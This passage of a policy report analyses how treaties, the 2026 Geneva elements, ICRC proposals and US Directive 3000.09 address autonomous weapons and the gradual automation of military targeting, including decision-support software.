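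| Could armies keep related technology? | Yes, including lasers for use against equipment | Yes, including anti-vehicle mines | Only if a ban can separate useful functions from loss of control |
| Can outsiders recognise it? | Often, from its design and effects | Usually, from the device and its victims | Rarely |

The laser ban covers only weapons "specifically designed" to blind. Anderson and colleagues cite this wording as evidence that the lawfulness of a weapon depends on its intended use. Such a test would not prohibit what Sudland did, because each change had a purpose that few governments would want to ban, such as clearer images or less typing, and perhaps nobody intended the combined result.

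The ICRC attributes part of the laser ban's success to its timing. States could comply fully because they had no such weapons in service to give up. It is too late to regulate software that already helps armies find targets before it enters service. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer (2021) argues that regulating autonomy in weapons is necessary and feasible, but difficult because it needs new diplomatic language and states do not want to lose the military benefits.

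The history of mines is more encouraging, since it shows that states can ban a weapon already in wide use. States first restricted mines in a 1980 protocol, then amended it in 1996 to add requirements such as fences, monitoring and limits on how long some mines could remain active. Most states then decided this was not enough and banned anti-personnel mines altogether. The number of victims has fallen greatly since then, according to the ICRC, although some military powers have refused to give up mines before their potential adversaries do. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty, so even a ban on a simple and recognisable device can lose support when states feel threatened.

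The mine treaty is also a useful model because its definition depends on what sets off the weapon. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would likewise cover Sudland's or Norland's system if it attacked people without an operator's approval, however the state had acquired it. But Sudland could avoid the ban by having an operator glance at each target for a second and press a key. A mine has no operator, so the states that banned mines never had to decide how much human attention was enough.

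## What states have agreed and proposed

States adopted a description of autonomous weapons in Geneva on 4 September 2026. A system would also fall outside that description if an operator glanced at each target for a second and pressed a key. States had discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014, and in the Group of Governmental Experts since 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress. The Group's latest mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind it would be. The elements are not a treaty and bind no state, but the Group works by consensus, so the United States and Russia accepted them along with the states that want a ban.

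### The elements of September 2026

Paragraph 25, which Sari quotes in EJIL: Talk!, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and other components "operating together". Together, they must be able to identify, select and engage a target with fatal results "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

The word "capable" makes this description broad. According to a United Nations transcript, the Chair put on record that the Group had considered defining these weapons by their designed purpose or primary function and had not done so. A Patriot battery can fire by itself, so it fits the description even while its crew keeps it in manual mode. Such a system would still fit if its manufacturer sold it as decision support.

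The description is now narrower than the November 2024 version, which required a system to "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. A system must now do all three. If an operator identifies three vehicles and leaves the munition to choose among them, the older wording clearly covers the munition, but the newer wording probably does not.

The campaign group Article 36 (2025) warned that an early phrase, "an integrated combination", could imply that all the functions had to be in one physical unit. Sari sees the opposite risk in "operating together". A missile battery can fire without data from a military weather station, so drafts that required functional integration would have excluded the station. But the two may well operate together, so this wording could include it.

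The prohibitions mostly repeat existing law. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or that nobody could use in compliance with IHL. It also prohibited the use of any autonomous weapon when its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the final text keeps restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law. The rule on unforeseeable effects is the most useful against gradual change, because it depends on where and how a commander uses a weapon. If she moves a munition from a desert to a town and uses the same munition where she cannot foresee what it will hit, she breaks the rule.

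The final text also affirms that compliance requires human judgement and control. The December draft listed measures by which states "should" ensure this:

- a responsible chain of command
- limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements
- a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission parameters without a person
- a way to deactivate the system in time

A week after the adoption, the Chair told a preparatory meeting that the final text still specified how people exercise control, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Türkiye recorded a permissive reading of the measure in paragraph 36(d), under which a system may perform autonomous functions, including self-protection, within mission parameters that a person authorised beforehand.

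In comments dated 4 September, Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged the Group to put the word "human" before both "judgment" and "control". One delegation had argued that the concept of human control was needed to establish who would be legally responsible for a violation, according to a United Nations transcript. In the transcripts, however, both the Chair and Türkiye call the adopted formula "control and human judgment". If that is the exact wording, a government could argue that a machine's built-in limits count as control.

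### What the last week removed

Some of the deleted wording had been in the text since December. The December draft required compliance with "international law, in particular IHL". Human Rights Watch says the final version covers only IHL, although the Chair described it slightly more broadly, as international law applicable in armed conflict. The final version also dropped a reference to ethical considerations and references to design and development. The December draft had said that states must take the prohibitions and measures into account when designing, developing and using these weapons. Where automation is gradual, the removal of design and development is probably the most damaging cut, because writing a software update is development work.

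The Group also removed references to predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. These terms were not in the December draft but had been added by the draft report of July 2026. In August the ICRC called the requirements essential to meaningful human control. A commander who must anticipate a weapon's effects still needs it to be predictable, but the text no longer explicitly calls for weapons to be built and tested to meet that need.

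Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on the changes. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, summarises a Washington Post report in which anonymous sources said that the two countries each brought about ten legal experts to a closed meeting, nearly twice as many people as other delegations, and rewrote the text during the last 15 hours of talks. By this account, smaller delegations could not keep up, and the deletions included a requirement for human review before an attack on a target that AI had selected. That requirement may be the December clause under which a human would assess legal obligations, with particular attention to the effects of the targeting functions. The State Department and the Russian foreign ministry did not respond to the newspaper.

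Austria gave a similar account in public at the preparatory meeting. It complained of deleted paragraphs and of "partly fundamental changes" that a few delegations had made at the last minute, but it still considered the text a solid basis for a treaty.

### The mandate of November 2026

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons then had to decide what to do with the elements. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, 70 of them parties to the Convention. Those 70 make up about 55 percent of the Convention's 128 parties, enough to win a vote but not to reach consensus.

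**Supporters of a treaty.** In October, 50 states, including France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, backed an Irish-led proposal for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) cites the Guardian for this. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign at the conference. Switzerland (2024) had earlier supported a "two-tier approach" that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

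Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions, that these weapons had great advantages, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The United States favoured voluntary norms. The United Kingdom did not join the Irish-led statement and asked for an approach with broad support. China wanted a mandate that everyone could accept.

The talks opened on 16 November and overran their deadline. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference ended on the morning of 21 November and gave the Group a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Guardian, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva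 After Russian Objections* (2026), also reports that it may carry no legal obligations.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article by a treaty advocate, describes how the wording changed on the last night. Supporters first gave up a "protocol" in favour of an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by half past three. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) likewise attributes the failure to Russia, while JURIST also names the United States. The accounts are compatible, since both countries had opposed a binding mandate before Russia fought over the final words.

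The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a "significant step forward". Løvold thinks it merely gives the United States and Russia a veto over any later move towards binding rules. But they would have had that veto under a negotiating mandate too, because the parties to the Convention would still have had to adopt the result by consensus. Supporters lost only an advance commitment that the result would be law, and they had already conceded most of that by two in the morning.

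States could move the negotiations to another forum, as they did for anti-personnel mines and later for cluster munitions. Russia has said that discussing autonomous weapons elsewhere would be counterproductive. Such a treaty could be stricter and finished sooner, but the states that use the most advanced targeting systems would probably not join.

### The ICRC's two additions

In August the ICRC supported the draft elements as a basis for negotiations but said a treaty would need two further rules. The first would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with target profiles that represent people. The second would restrict all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. Human Rights Watch mentions neither rule in its account of the final text.

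The first rule depends on what sets off the weapon, so a weapon that recognises tanks would still be lawful even though a tank has a crew. The ICRC fears violations in combat, and also that weapons set off by detecting people would spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Human rights law allows the police to use lethal force only as a last resort, and a weapon that fires at anyone matching a profile could hardly meet that standard.

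The second rule addresses the problem of a bus that carries soldiers in the morning and civilians in the afternoon. The ICRC notes that earlier drafts contained such a limit, and cites the December draft as an example. But the December wording was "military objects", which is looser because the bus is arguably a military object while the soldiers are aboard.

Under these two rules, the invented strike unit could let its system hunt rocket launchers, but it could not widen the target profile to the civilian-type trucks that supply them or to the men who operate them. A commander would not need to decide whether such a change was "material", because the new targets would be outside the permitted class. But a force also could not use autonomous weapons against a bridge, a hotel full of troops or an infantry assault, even where an attack would be lawful. An army that expects jamming to cut its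 operators off from their weapons will find this restriction hard to accept.

### National policies

The American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in 2023. Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it at both stages, along with the under secretary for research at the first and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these approvals for an urgent military need, but not the legal review.

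Several categories are exempt from senior approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons without an autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attack by engaging objects, such as incoming missiles
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles in the same way
- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, for example by jamming them

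So a ship's close-in gun and a missile that homes in on a target chosen by a person are both exempt. The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous even if software finds, tracks and ranks potential targets, as long as an operator selects the targets. It also allows the operator to select "specific target groups", which is close to the exception for a "specific group of targets" in paragraph 25 of the Geneva text.

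The directive deals with modifications better than the Geneva drafts do. A modified autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or target sets differ substantially from those of the weapon previously approved. Because the comparison is with the approved version, ten small updates can add up to a substantial difference. But the first exemption weakens this protection, because a semi-autonomous munition that never went through senior review has no approved version to be compared with, and its owners have to notice for themselves when it acquires an autonomous mode.

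This policy may not last. According to Yu, President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update it within 90 days, and the Pentagon had not released a new version by late September. The "any lawful use" terms that the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic would have left limits on autonomous weapons to law and to policies that the government can rewrite.

British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Britain's principles for defence AI also apply to software that is not part of a weapon. China's approach is much narrower. In a 2022 working paper, it classed autonomous weapons as "unacceptable" only if, among other things, nobody can stop them once they have started and they learn and expand their functions by themselves. A force could automate every step of the strike unit's work without fielding such a weapon, as long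 as people could still stop the system.

### The texts and the four routes

Gradual automation can happen inside a weapon, through decision support, through looser conditions of use, or through a network. The binding rules and the proposals for new ones are strongest on automation inside a weapon and through a network.

**How far the main texts reach each route**

| Text | Inside the weapon | Decision support with human approval | Looser conditions of use | Network |
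|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva elements, 2026 | Once the weapon can select and engage by itself | No | Where effects become unforeseeable | Once the parts together can engage without a person |
| ICRC's two additions | Once the weapon is autonomous | No | Where the new targets are people or not military by nature | Once the network is autonomous |
| US directive, 2023 | Yes, with exemptions | Only for functions built into a weapon, and without senior review | Where missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially | Where the network counts as a weapon system |

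The Geneva elements would cover the strike unit from step 5, when the system fires unless somebody vetoes the strike. They would not cover it at step 4, when the commander approves forty targets in an hour, because her approval is an intervention. Paragraph 25 sets no minimum time or attention for an intervention, so an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name from Lavender intervenes just as one who spends a day on it does. Although Lavender targets only people, the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not cover it either.

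This exclusion is deliberate. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' explanatory page *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* distinguishes these weapons from AI in "an assistance role". Its example is a computer vision system that draws an operator's attention to objects but cannot respond to them, which fairly describes Maven in 2017.

The capability test could narrow the gap a little. Suppose the strike unit's software at step 4 already contains the automatic mode that the unit will switch on at step 5. Together, the software and weapon are then capable of firing without a person, so the elements arguably apply at step 4. That reading would not cover a program that produces a list for staff to copy into another system. It also leaves unclear how much reprogramming a system can need and still count as "capable", since engineers could eventually give most armed drones an automatic mode.

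The exclusion has an especially odd result for automation bias. Under the December draft, states were to prevent and mitigate this bias only in connection with autonomous weapons. But the bias matters most where a person has to approve a machine's output, and the draft excludes most of those systems.

### Declarations on military AI

States have addressed decision support in broader texts on military AI, none of which is binding. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration that expressly includes decision support systems. More than fifty states endorsed it, but Russia and China did not. The declaration calls for senior officials to oversee high-consequence uses, and for training so that people who use military AI or approve its use understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias.

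In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle. It also asked for governments' views on military AI, with a specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, thereby recognising that the Geneva talks do not cover much of military AI. Such a resolution can start a discussion and record what most governments think, but it contains no guidance for officers on how to review target lists.

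These texts cover decision support but contain very little detail. An army could endorse the declaration, train its reviewers for an afternoon and still give them only 20 seconds per target. The Geneva drafts have more of the necessary detail, such as limits on the number of engagements and testing in realistic conditions, and much of it could apply to software that proposes targets. For example, a cap on engagements could become a cap on approvals per reviewer. However, the Group's new mandate is for an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, so software that proposes targets for a person to approve will probably remain outside its work until at least the end of 2028.
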